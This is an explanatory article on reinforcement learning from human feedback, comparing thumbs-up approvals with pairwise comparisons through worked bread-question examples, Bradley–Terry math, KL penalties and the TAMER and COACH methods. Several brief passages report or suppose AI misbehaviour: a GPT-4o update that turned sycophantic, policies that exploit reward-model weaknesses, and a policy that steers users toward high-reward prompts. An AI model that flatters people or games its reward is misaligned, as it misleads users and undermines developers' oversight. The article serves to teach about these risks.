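# Learning from noisy and changing human feedback: binary approval compared with pairwise preferences

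## Approvals, comparisons and reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, such as the score in a video game, and the system learns by trial and error to collect more of it. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question, so RLHF uses human judgements instead. Chatbot developers first train a language model to predict text, then to imitate answers that people have written. They then use RLHF to train it to produce the kind of answer people favour, relying on judgements that can be wrong and can change.

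### One prompt, two responses

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why their bread came out dense. Response A contains two likely causes, a weak starter and too short a rise, and a way to tell which one it was. Response B contains reassurance and a few general baking tips.

A developer can get feedback on these responses in two ways. One is to show a person a single response with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and the click is an approval signal. The other is to show A and B together and ask which is better, which gives a pairwise comparison. In both cases the person judging is called a rater, whether they are a paid annotator or an ordinary user. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes the up-or-down vote as the minimal signal a developer can collect, and adds that in practice almost everyone trains on comparisons.

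A third option is to ask raters for a mark out of ten. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried asking for absolute numbers early on. They found that people had trouble making fine distinctions consistently, and that comparisons were almost as useful as numbers in synthetic tests. An approval avoids the fine distinctions, but it is still an absolute judgement because the rater has to decide where "good enough" begins, which a comparison doesn't require.

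Approvals and pairwise preferences both end up as zeros and ones. In *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of how Meta trains its social chatbots, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) label each comparison 1 if the rater preferred the first response and 0 if the rater preferred the second. They label each user reaction 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not, and the loss function has the same form for both. The word "binary" could therefore describe either format, but from here on it means approval of a single response.

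Researchers used live approval to train agents before they used comparisons. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presented TAMER, a framework for teaching software agents through a trainer's real-time feedback. Knox, Stone and Breazeal later applied it to a physical robot in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, and MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues trained another with a method called COACH in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the use of comparisons to a separate origin, two independent papers published in 2011. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues extended the idea to deep neural networks. People compared video clips one or two seconds long, and about an hour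 of these comparisons taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Ziegler and colleagues applied comparisons to language models two years later, and chatbot developers followed. Developers then returned to approval, which chatbot users give without being paid. Han, Chen and colleagues trained a Meta model to earn more heart-emoji reactions in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic.

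### Utility, threshold and the logistic function

The clicks in both formats are supposed to reveal utility, written u(x, y), which is the value that a rater places on response y to prompt x. Nobody observes utility directly. Let response A have utility 1 and response B utility 0.

An approval also depends on how demanding the rater is. The approval threshold, c, is the utility at which a rater is as likely to approve as to disapprove. Let c be 0.5, halfway between the utilities of the two responses.

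If raters were perfectly consistent, they would approve of A every time and of B never. Real raters waver, and the usual way to express this is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

σ(z) is 0.5 at z = 0, 0.73 at z = 1 and 0.88 at z = 2. For negative numbers, σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so σ(−1) is 0.27. The chance that a rater approves of a response is then σ(u(x, y) − c), which gives the following results.

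| Response | Utility | Utility minus threshold | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| B | 0 | −0.5 | 38% |

For comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model applies the same function to the difference between the two utilities, which gives A a 73% chance of winning. By convention, one extra unit of utility multiplies the odds of approval by e, about 2.7. The utilities are made up for the example, but they are plausible, because in the data that reward-model designers work with, a clearly better answer can lose about a quarter of its comparisons.

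### From judgements to a trained model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible response. For simplicity, suppose the starting policy gives only two responses to the bread question, A and B, each half the time.

To begin training, developers take a set of prompts and have the policy write several responses to each. Ziegler and colleagues sampled four at a time, so that raters had more than two answers to choose from for each prompt they read. Raters then judge the responses. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare two clips. They could also call a tie, which counted as half a vote for each clip, or decline to compare the clips, which removed the pair from the data.

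Next the developers fit a reward model, a model trained on the feedback to give any response a numerical score r(x, y). They usually start with a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with one that outputs a single number. With comparisons, the predicted chance that A beats B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the loss is 0.31 when the rater picks A and 1.31 when the rater picks B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average loss over all the labels. For a single pair, the average is lowest when the predicted probability that A wins equals the share of raters who chose A. The procedure for approvals is the same, except that the model takes one response and predicts the chance of a thumbs-up.

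Having raters reward the policy directly would be too expensive, because they would have to judge every response it produced in training. Ziegler and colleagues' policy produced two million responses in training, while their largest human datasets held about 60,000 judgements. The reward model scores the rest in place of the raters, including many responses unlike any a rater has seen.

The final step is to optimise the policy: let it write responses, score them with the reward model, and shift probability towards those that score well. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that maximising the score alone can make training unstable and lead the policy to exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting policy, and maximise

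average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy, π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. For a given prompt it is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over responses y drawn from the new policy. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows when the new policy favours responses that the old one rarely gave.

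To see the trade-off in the bread example, suppose the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0, and β is 1. The starting policy has an average reward of 0.5 and no penalty. Always answering with A raises the reward to 1 but brings a penalty of 0.69, which leaves 0.31, less than the starting policy's 0.5. The best policy answers with A 73% of the time, for a reward of 0.73 and a penalty of 0.11, which leaves 0.62. In general, the best policy is found by multiplying each response's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. If β is 0.1 instead, the best policy answers with A more than 99.99% of the time.

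In a real system the responses are long, and developers estimate the penalty piece by piece. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward model's score usually arrives at the end of the response, while the penalty applies to each token (the word or word fragment that the model produces at each step). Ziegler and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are still meaningful, and that in their style experiments it also kept the text coherent and on topic, which the raters had not been asked to judge. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. If the reward model had scored B one point above A, the same calculation would have raised B to 73%.

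Developers often repeat this loop. As the policy changes, its responses become less like the ones raters first judged, and the reward model becomes less reliable on them. Ziegler and colleagues tested whether collecting judgements throughout training would help. On one summarisation task, raters preferred the resulting policy to one trained only on early judgements 71% of the time, but on simpler style tasks it made no real difference. Nie and colleagues went through 15 versions of their model in under two years. Over that much time, new feedback corrects the reward model, but the people giving it may have changed their standards or wishes since the first batch.

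### Five ways the feedback can mislead

**Random error** is label error that does not depend on the content of the response, such as when someone rating an answer on a crowded bus hits the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, in addition to the variation the logistic function already describes, because people slip at a steady rate even when one option is obviously better. If a tenth of the ratings of the bread answers were coin flips, A's approval rate would go from 62% to 61% and B's from 38% to 39%. The gap narrows, but A stays ahead, and a developer with enough labels can still detect the difference.

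More labels do not correct **systematic error**, in which raters favour responses with particular features, such as flattery or confidence. For example, a patient might rate a doctor with a soothing manner above one with the right diagnosis, which is an error if the patient came for the diagnosis. Ziegler and colleagues found a likely case in their summarisation models, which learned to copy whole sentences from the source text. Raters preferred the results even to summaries written by people, and the researchers suspected that some raters were using copying as a quick check on accuracy. Labels from more raters with the same habit would only have strengthened the reward model's bias towards copying.

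**Selection bias** distorts feedback data when the responses that receive feedback differ from those that do not, even if every label is honest and correct. Hotel reviews, for example, come mostly from guests whose stay was wonderful or dreadful. In Han and colleagues' data, only about 0.1% of chatbot messages received a heart, and users often left one to end a conversation warmly. The other 99.9% counted as zeros, although most of those users had probably not formed an opinion either way.

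The remaining two problems involve time. **Threshold drift** is a change in how good a response must be to win approval, with the ranking of responses unchanged. A driving instructor may praise a pupil for pulling away without stalling in the first lesson, but be disappointed by the same start in the tenth. MacGlashan and colleagues found something close to this when they had people train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing forbidden squares. Every dog ended with the same safe but roundabout route. Trainers who had earlier watched their dog walk straight through the forbidden squares gave its first step on that route an average of +9.8, on a scale from −50 to 50. Trainers whose dog had taken the roundabout route all along gave the same step an average of −18.3. The two groups were different people, so the result doesn't show that any one trainer's threshold moved, but it does suggest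 that the threshold depends on what the learner has done so far.

**Preference change** is a change in which responses a person values more. After fifty loaves, the home baker who once wanted an explanation would rather have a short list of tips. The old and new labels are both correct, but together they cause a problem because the standard methods fit one fixed reward to all of them. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) point out in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that human preferences drift constantly with experience.

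Approval data can make these last two hard to tell apart. If the baker's threshold rises from 0.5 to 1.5, A's approval rate drops from 62% to 38%. The same drop occurs if the threshold stays at 0.5 and the two responses swap utilities, so that A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. A developer who tracked only A couldn't distinguish the two cases. B's approval rate would distinguish them, because it falls to 18% in the first case and rises to 62% in the second. Comparing A with B directly would also work, because the baker still prefers A 73% of the time after the threshold moves, but only 27% of the time after the swap.

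## What an approval and a comparison each measure

An approval measures how far a response lies above or below a rater's threshold. A comparison measures how far apart two responses lie. In symbols:

P(approve y) = σ(u(x, y) − c)

P(A preferred to B) = σ(u(x, A) − u(x, B))

In the bread example, these formulas gave approval rates of 62% for A and 38% for B, and a 73% preference for A. Only the approval formula includes the threshold, and most of the differences between the formats follow from that.

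### Where the formulas come from

Zermelo published the comparison formula in 1928 for use in chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect about two dozen ways to derive it. One starts from a rater whose opinion wavers. When choosing, the rater values A at u(x, A) plus a random amount and B at u(x, B) plus another, and picks whichever total is higher. If both random amounts come from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the difference between them follows a logistic distribution, and A wins with probability σ(u(x, A) − u(x, B)). Normally distributed amounts give a slightly different curve, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, but Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit data almost equally well.

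The same reasoning applies to approvals. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) uses an "outside option" from economics, which lets the rater reject every response. Rejection also has a value, the threshold c, which is noisy in the same way as the value of a response. Approving a response means preferring it to the outside option, so the chance of approval is σ(u(x, y) − c).

### The Bradley–Terry loss

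Call the winner of a comparison y_w and the loser y_l, so that the reward model gives the rater's choice a probability of σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms, and the best scores are the ones that make the product largest. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Reversing the sign and dividing by the number of comparisons, n, gives the loss that developers minimise:

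L = −(1/n) × Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Suppose 73 of 100 raters choose A over B, and let d be A's score minus B's. The slope of the loss with respect to d is σ(d) − 0.73, so the loss is lowest when d is about 1, the true difference in utility. Scores of 1 and 0 give the same difference as scores of 101 and 100, so both pairs minimize the loss.

Real datasets almost never have 100 raters on one pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that a response typically appears in only one comparison, which is far too little data to estimate its score separately. A reward model instead predicts scores from features of the text, so judgements of other answers about bread help to estimate A's score. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features, and Liu and colleagues show that minimising the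 loss is then ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. A feature with the same value in both responses has a difference of zero, so the data cannot determine its weight.

### What cancels

Suppose a strict rater has a threshold of 1.5 and a lenient rater has a threshold of −0.5. If the strict rater judges A and the lenient rater judges B, A has a 38% chance of approval and B has a 62% chance, the reverse of the original figures. Yet if either rater compared the two directly, they would prefer A 73% of the time.

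Assigning responses to raters at random prevents the reversal but leaves a smaller error. If each rater judges A half the time and B half the time, the pooled approval rates are 60% and 40%. A model that assumes one threshold for everyone would estimate the difference in utility as 0.79 instead of 1, because the average of two logistic curves is flatter than either curve.

The difficulty of the prompt cancels in the same way. Write the utility as u(x, y) = q(x, y) + b(x), where b(x) is the same for every response to the prompt. Then:

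u(x, A) − u(x, B) = q(x, A) + b(x) − q(x, B) − b(x) = q(x, A) − q(x, B)

Suppose the baker instead asks how to rescue a burnt loaf. No answer will please them much, so b(x) falls by 2, while the difference between a good answer and a vague one stays at 1. Approval of the good answer drops to 18%, below the 38% that the vague answer received on the original question, but the good answer still wins 73% of comparisons. The effects of the rater's mood and the look of the website also cancel in a comparison if they add the same amount to both responses.

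A reward model trained on single judgements can, in principle, learn which prompts are hard, since it reads the prompt. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, studied what happens when it can't. Using numerical scores instead of binary approvals, they compared fitting the scores themselves with fitting the differences between scores for the same prompt. They proved that if the scores contain a prompt-level term that the model cannot represent, the guarantee for fitting raw scores includes an error that taking differences removes. But taking differences also discards information about how high the scores are. In simulations without a prompt-level term, where good and bad responses to the same prompt rarely appeared together, fitting the raw scores led to better choices. As the prompt-level term grew, fitting differences became the better method.

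Lee and colleagues also tried both methods on responses from a small Llama model, scored by three existing reward models. Using score differences led to clearly better choices once each training prompt had at least 64 scored responses. With 512, it reduced the shortfall from the best available response by 10% to 24%. Human raters usually see far fewer responses per prompt, and no humans took part, so the experiment is better evidence that the cancellation works mathematically than that comparisons are a good way to ask people for feedback.

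A comparison cancels only influences that add equally to the utility of both responses. If B flatters the baker and A does not, the flattery counts in B's favour in both approvals and comparisons. Inattention doesn't cancel either, because it multiplies the difference between the responses. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a distracted rater as responding to only a fraction of the difference in utility. A rater with half attention and a difference of 2 prefers the better response 73% of the time, the same as a rater with full attention and a difference of 1, so the Bradley–Terry model estimates a difference of 1 in both cases. For small differences, halving the attention also cuts the information in a label to about a quarter, so a few careful comparisons can be more informative than many careless ones.

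### The missing constant

The cancellation that removes nuisances also removes the level. Here are three situations with the threshold held at 0.5:

| Situation | Utility of A | Utility of B | Approve A | Approve B | Prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | 4 | 3 | 97% | 92% | 73% |
| Original example | 1 | 0 | 62% | 38% | 73% |
| Both bad | −2 | −3 | 8% | 3% | 73% |

A developer with only comparisons cannot tell these situations apart, however many raters take part. Comparisons determine the utilities for a prompt only up to an added constant, which can differ between prompts, so a score of 3 on one question and 2 on another does not mean that the first answer is better. Sun and colleagues question the practice of comparing only responses to the same prompt. Comparisons across prompts would determine how the constants differ, but the judgements would again depend on the prompts'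 difficulty, and one constant shared by all prompts would remain unknown.

Approvals determine more than comparisons do, but they still don't determine utility. They determine u(x, y) − c, the margin by which utility exceeds the rater's threshold. Adding 2 to every utility and to the threshold leaves every approval rate unchanged, so low approval may mean bad responses or a demanding rater. Rho and Lee let the threshold vary with the prompt, arguing that people tolerate small errors more readily in a poem than in a factual answer. Their reward model learns the margin without estimating the threshold itself, and a positive margin means the response is acceptable for that prompt.

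For training the policy, the missing constant turns out not to matter. Recall that the policy maximises the average reward minus β times the KL penalty. Add a constant k(x) to the score of every response to prompt x. The average reward of any policy π becomes:

Σ π(y | x) × (r(x, y) + k(x)) = Σ π(y | x) × r(x, y) + k(x)

because the probabilities add up to one. The penalty does not involve the scores, so it stays the same. Every policy's total therefore rises by exactly k(x), and whichever policy was best before is still the best. In the bread example with β equal to 1, scores of 1 and 0 lead to a policy that answers with A 73% of the time. Scores of 11 and 10 lead to the same policy, as do scores of −9 and −10.

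In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove this result and build a training method on it. They rewrite the reward as β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π is the best policy for that reward. That term cancels in a comparison, so they can train the policy on raters' choices without fitting a separate reward model.

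The proof assumes that the prompts come from a fixed source, but in a long conversation each answer affects what the user asks next. If each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant, a policy rewarded for the total score over a conversation could increase its reward by steering the user towards prompts with high constants.

### Where the level matters

A policy trained on comparisons alone will answer with A 73% of the time even if A and B are both terrible. To decide whether to show an answer, a developer needs a threshold for acceptable quality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes this point about safety filters and about systems that pass hard questions to another model. These uses need a further calibration step to turn Bradley–Terry scores into probabilities that a response is correct. More comparisons of the same kind can't provide this calibration, so the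 developer also needs some absolute labels, such as approvals.

The problem is easiest to see in best-of-N sampling, in which a system writes N responses and shows the user the one with the highest score. If all N are bad, the user gets the least bad. Rho and Lee tested this with a small model that continued film reviews. A sentiment classifier with random noise added acted as the rater and could choose either of two continuations or reject both. The resulting reward model had a meaningful zero, and average quality improved with more samples. But across 1,000 prompts, the number of unacceptable responses that the system scored as acceptable rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32. This happens because the highest of many noisy scores is often an overestimate.

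The remedy was to raise the bar as the number of samples grew. The system wrote 16 responses, stopped if the best one cleared the bar, and otherwise wrote 16 more and applied a higher bar. This cut false acceptances from 210 to 63, while average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466 on the classifier's scale of −1 to 1. If nothing cleared the bar, the system could decline to answer. The simulated raters followed the assumed model exactly, so results with people may be less clean. Still, the experiment shows that a developer needs both a zero point and an allowance for error around it.

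Rho and Lee also mention HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset whose raters could mark that neither response was valid. Its developers used that label to clean the data and threw out those examples, which were among the most useful in the set for a reward model that has to recognise bad answers. A developer can also measure the level with ordinary comparisons by making "I can't help with that" one of the two responses. Raters then judge whether the other response is better than no answer, at least for the prompts where the developer includes that option.

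Developers also need to know the level of quality to track it over time. Suppose a new version of the chatbot improves both bread answers by 1. Approval rises from 62% to 82% for A and from 38% to 62% for B, but raters still prefer A in 73% of comparisons between the two new answers. Comparing new answers with old ones would reveal the improvement, but the developer has to plan for this and keep the old answers. Approval rates, however, also change when raters' thresholds change, even if the answers are no better or worse.

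### How much information a label carries

Suppose the noise is logistic and equally large in both formats, and the developer knows the threshold. How precisely does each format measure the difference in utility between A and B?

If a rater answers yes with probability p, the Fisher information in the label is p(1 − p). This measures how sharply the label narrows down the quantity inside the logistic function. It peaks at 0.25 when p is one half, and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes predictable. With many labels, the variance of the estimate is roughly 1 / (p(1 − p)) divided by the number of labels. For the two formats, this gives:

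- **Approvals:** 1 / (0.62 × 0.38) is about 4.3 for A and the same for B. The variance of a difference between independent estimates is the sum of their variances, about 8.5.
- **Comparisons:** 1 / (0.73 × 0.27) is about 5.1.

These figures are rates per label, and one label is not enough to estimate a utility. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of the estimated difference in utility is about 0.23. With 100 approval labels on each response, it is about 0.29, and matching the precision of the comparisons would take about 167 labels on each. The developer doesn't need to know the approval threshold to estimate the difference if it is the same for both responses, because it cancels when the developer subtracts one estimate from the other.

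If the threshold falls to −3, raters approve of A 98% of the time and of B 95% of the time. The variance rises to about 57 for A and 22 for B, or 79 for the difference, while the variance from a comparison stays at 5.1. The developer would need more than 15 times as many approval labels on each response as comparisons to reach the same precision.

The reason is that approvals distinguish A from B mainly when a rater approves of one and not the other. Suppose each rater judges both responses separately, with independent errors. At the original threshold, 39% of raters approve only of A and 14% approve only of B. A's share of these split verdicts is 39 out of 53, or 73%, the same as the comparison figure. The figures match because the approval formula has the same shape as the Rasch model, and Hamilton and colleagues list the Bradley–Terry model as a conditional form of the Rasch model. The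 threshold disappears once the developer looks only at split verdicts. When the threshold falls to −3, A's share of the split verdicts is still 73%, but only about 6% of raters give one, and nearly all the rest approve of both.

*Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a learner tries to locate the centre of a bell curve from random points. Each point's reward is proportional to the height of the curve at that point, and the point is labelled positive if its reward is above zero. The curve is above zero everywhere, so every label is positive and adds no information beyond the points themselves. Comparisons still help, because the point with the higher reward is nearer the centre.

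Comparisons have the same weakness when one response nearly always wins. It is then easy to learn which response is better but hard to learn by how much. If the difference in utility were 4, A would win 98% of comparisons, and the variance would be about 57. Approvals with a threshold halfway between the two responses would have a variance of about 19. Under these assumptions, approvals with that threshold have a lower variance than comparisons once the difference passes about 2.1, where the better response wins 89% of the time. Sun and colleagues likewise advise comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

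The assumption of equal noise matters as much as the threshold. In Rho and Lee's model, an approval is as noisy as a comparison because the threshold varies as much as a response does. The threshold might vary less for a rater using a strict checklist. If approvals had half the noise variance of comparisons, the original 8.5 would fall to about 4.5, and approvals would be slightly ahead. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) similarly proved in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that the error with numerical scores and the error with comparisons shrink at the same rate as labels accumulate, up to a constant factor. The better format therefore depends on how noisy each judgement is, which has to be measured in experiments on people.

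With more than two responses, the choice of pairs also matters. If raters compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs, no amount of data will rank all four. Approvals avoid this problem as long as the threshold is shared. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measured how well the comparisons in four public datasets covered the differences that mattered on a common test. A reward model trained on SHP, which had the best coverage, ranked 78% of test pairs correctly, compared with 74% for one trained on HH-RLHF, which had wider score differences but much poorer coverage. The model trained on UltraFeedback did best, at 82%. UltraFeedback had the widest score differences and the second-best coverage, and it also supplied the test prompts.

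### If the model is wrong

Some of these conclusions hold without the logistic curve. Shah and colleagues analyse a family of models in which the chance of preferring A is an increasing function of the difference in utility, so a constant added to both utilities cancels in all of them. The proof about the best policy also holds, since it assumes nothing about raters. The variances of 8.5 and 5.1 do depend on the logistic curve, as does the exact match between split verdicts and comparisons.

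The estimated size of a difference between scores may also be wrong. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. That is true if the system picks the response with the highest score, but a policy with a KL penalty also depends on how far apart the scores are. Doubling the scores of A and B from 1 and 0 to 2 and 0 preserves their order but raises the policy's probability of choosing A from 73% to 88%.

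Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) proved in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that comparisons may not determine the best policy when the curve is unknown, even if only two candidates for it remain. The same can happen when raters are perfectly consistent. Comparisons can measure differences in utility only if raters are sometimes inconsistent, because a rater who picks A every time, whether A is slightly or vastly better, reveals only the order. The order alone doesn't determine whether a reliable, middling answer is preferable to a gamble between an excellent one and a useless one.

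The Bradley–Terry model can also fail because of how developers build pairs. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model holds if the preferred and rejected responses come from separate, independent sources, and they warn about pairs in which someone made the preferred response by editing the rejected one. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee and Balcan (2026) find that the model generally fails when developers pair the best and worst responses from the same batch, although the error shrinks as the batch grows. In such cases, training still produces scores that are the closest Bradley–Terry fit to the preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. In a simulation with about 131,000 comparisons, predicted preference probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley–Terry model held and 6.6 points when it did not.

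Intransitive preferences are a more serious problem, because no set of utilities can represent them. Hamilton and colleagues state that the Bradley–Terry model requires the odds of A beating B, times the odds of B beating C, to equal the odds of A beating C. Suppose the baking site has three equal groups of users. One ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Each user is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the answers equal scores and predicts a 50% split for every pair. If the developer never compares C with A, the model fits the other two pairs exactly but predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%.

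Wang and colleagues replace the highest-scoring answer in such cases with a von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy. Here, that policy gives each of A, B and C a third of the time. Approvals would not have shown the cycle. If each user approves only of their favourite, all three answers get 33% approval, and the developer sees a tie.

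## How models are trained on approval labels

A thumbs-up on response A is recorded as a 1, and the developer has to decide how to interpret it. It could be the reward for A, a measure of how A compares with the policy's usual answers, or one vote from a population of raters who approve of A, for example, 62% of the time. These interpretations lead to different updates, and the differences matter most when the approval threshold changes during training.

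| Method | What a thumbs-up on A stands for | What the update does |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | The size of the reward for A | Moves the predicted reward for A towards the feedback |
| COACH | A is better than the policy's usual behaviour | Makes A more probable |
| Classifier reward model | One "yes" from raters who approve with some probability | Raises A's score, by less if approval was already likely |
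| BCO and KTO | A lies above a reference point | Makes A more probable, by an amount that depends on its distance from the reference point |

### TAMER: predicting the feedback

TAMER, Knox and Stone's framework for live feedback, fits a model to what the trainer gives. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, set out the procedure. In the simplest case the agent holds one prediction for each action, and after each piece of feedback:

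new prediction = old prediction + α × (feedback − old prediction)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how much one piece of feedback changes the prediction. The agent then takes the action with the highest prediction. It does not add up rewards over time, because TAMER assumes the trainer has already considered the action's later effects. Someone who praises a chess move, for example, has presumably thought about the moves that could follow. When Shah, Halpern and colleagues simulated a trainer who rewarded only the immediate result of each step, TAMER did badly.

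The other assumption is that the quantity being predicted stays the same over time. If a trainer gives the same action a large reward on Monday and a small one on Friday, TAMER lowers its estimate of the action's value.

### COACH: feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH for trainers who judge an action against what the learner normally does. The technical name for this comparison is the advantage. For a single answer to a single question, it is:

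advantage of y = u(x, y) − average utility of the policy's responses to x

(In tasks with many steps, both terms also include the rewards that follow.) The average takes the place of the approval threshold, so the threshold rises as the policy improves. Suppose the raters of the bread answers judge in exactly this way:

| Policy's probability of A | Average utility | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Approve A | Approve B |
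|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 62% | 38% |
| 73% | 0.73 | 0.27 | −0.73 | 57% | 32% |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.99 | 50% | 27% |

Approval of A falls from 62% to 50% although A has not changed. The chatbot's overall approval rate stays at about 50%, so a developer watching that number would conclude that training had achieved nothing.

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, write the COACH update in a compact form:

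change in θ = α × f × ∇ log π(y | x)

θ stands for the policy's parameters, and f is the feedback: 1 for praise, −1 for criticism and 0 for silence. The last term is the direction in parameter space that makes y more probable. Praise therefore always makes a response more likely, however faint it is, and silence changes nothing.

The update also still works when the threshold moves for all responses at once. The term ∇ log π(y | x) averages to zero over the policy's own responses because probabilities sum to one, so adding the same amount to the feedback on every response doesn't change the expected update. With binary feedback this holds only approximately, because moving the threshold changes the average feedback by different amounts for different responses. At the original threshold of 0.5, feedback averages 0.24 on A and −0.24 on B. If the threshold rises to 1.5, the averages become −0.24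 and −0.64. Raters now mostly disapprove of A, but they disapprove of B more, so a policy that gives each answer half the time still moves towards A, about a fifth more slowly than before.

This argument requires the policy to keep sampling both responses. Arumugam and colleagues' agent instead always took its most probable action, because trainers found it hard to judge an agent that kept switching between behaviours. The researchers gave up the theoretical guarantee but still trained agents in the game Minecraft from raw pixels in 10 to 15 minutes.

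### Why a fixed reward misreads fading praise

MacGlashan and colleagues point to three earlier studies in which trainers gave less feedback as learning went on, one of them with an agent in an online chat room. Fatigue would produce the same pattern, but the virtual-dog experiment rules it out because trainers praised or punished the same step, at the same point in the session, depending on the dog's earlier behaviour. A third group of trainers, who had watched their dog take the best route, gave the first step of the roundabout route an average of −10.8. Trainers whose dog had behaved badly gave weak praise that varied a lot from person to person. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on what the learner did before, but the evidence that feedback gradually declines comes from the earlier studies.

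Arumugam and colleagues note that a fixed reward function would give correct behaviour the same positive reward forever, whereas a human trainer eventually stops praising it. Suppose TAMER predicts a reward of 4 for action A, after a trainer's enthusiastic early praise, and 2 for action B. The trainer now thinks of A as normal and gives it only 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the prediction for A drops to 2.5, and after a second reward of 1 it drops to 1.75. This is below the prediction for B, so the agent switches to B even though the trainer's feedback on A was positive both times.

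MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. Using TAMER, they gave it a burst of rapid rewards to teach it to stay, then taught it to drive forward. When they put out both objects, the robot correctly stayed, but after they rewarded it once for staying, it drove forward.

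They constructed this scenario to show the problem, so it is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs. In the wider trial, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned three and tended to forget earlier lessons. But the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately tapered the praise, which suits COACH. Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that TAMER had difficulty with advantage feedback in a simulated grid, though they mention other experiments in which it did well. Both results are possible in principle, because the best action always has the highest advantage and a model will choose it if it tracks the changing feedback quickly enough. Shah and colleagues also found that COACH ignores discounting (valuing later rewards less), so it can settle on the wrong behaviour when the feedback takes the form of immediate rewards.

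Fading praise does more damage when a developer pools feedback from different stages of training. Suppose a middling answer to the bread question has a utility of 0.5. Early on, when the policy nearly always gives B, the middling answer has an advantage of 0.5 and earns praise. Later, when the policy nearly always gives A, A has an advantage of about zero and gets a neutral response. A single reward function fitted to both batches would rank the middling answer above A. COACH avoids this only if it uses feedback soon after the trainer gives it. Arumugam and colleagues stored and reused old feedback, correcting for changes in the policy's action probabilities, but that correction doesn't account for the trainer having judged answers against an older policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists how the speed of change in a reward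 signal relates to the learner's stability as an unresolved question.

### A classifier that predicts approval

Chatbot developers collect clicks from huge numbers of people and train on them later, so they usually treat an approval as a draw from a probability. The reward model outputs a score r(x, y), and σ(r(x, y)) is the predicted chance of a thumbs-up. The cross-entropy loss for one label is:

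- **Thumbs-up:** −log σ(r(x, y))
- **Thumbs-down:** −log(1 − σ(r(x, y)))

The slope of this loss with respect to the score is the predicted probability minus the label. If the model predicts a 62% chance of approval for A, a thumbs-up raises A's score in proportion to 0.38, and a thumbs-down lowers it in proportion to 0.62. These changes cancel when 62 of every 100 raters approve. The scores settle at 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, which are the margins u(x, y) − c.

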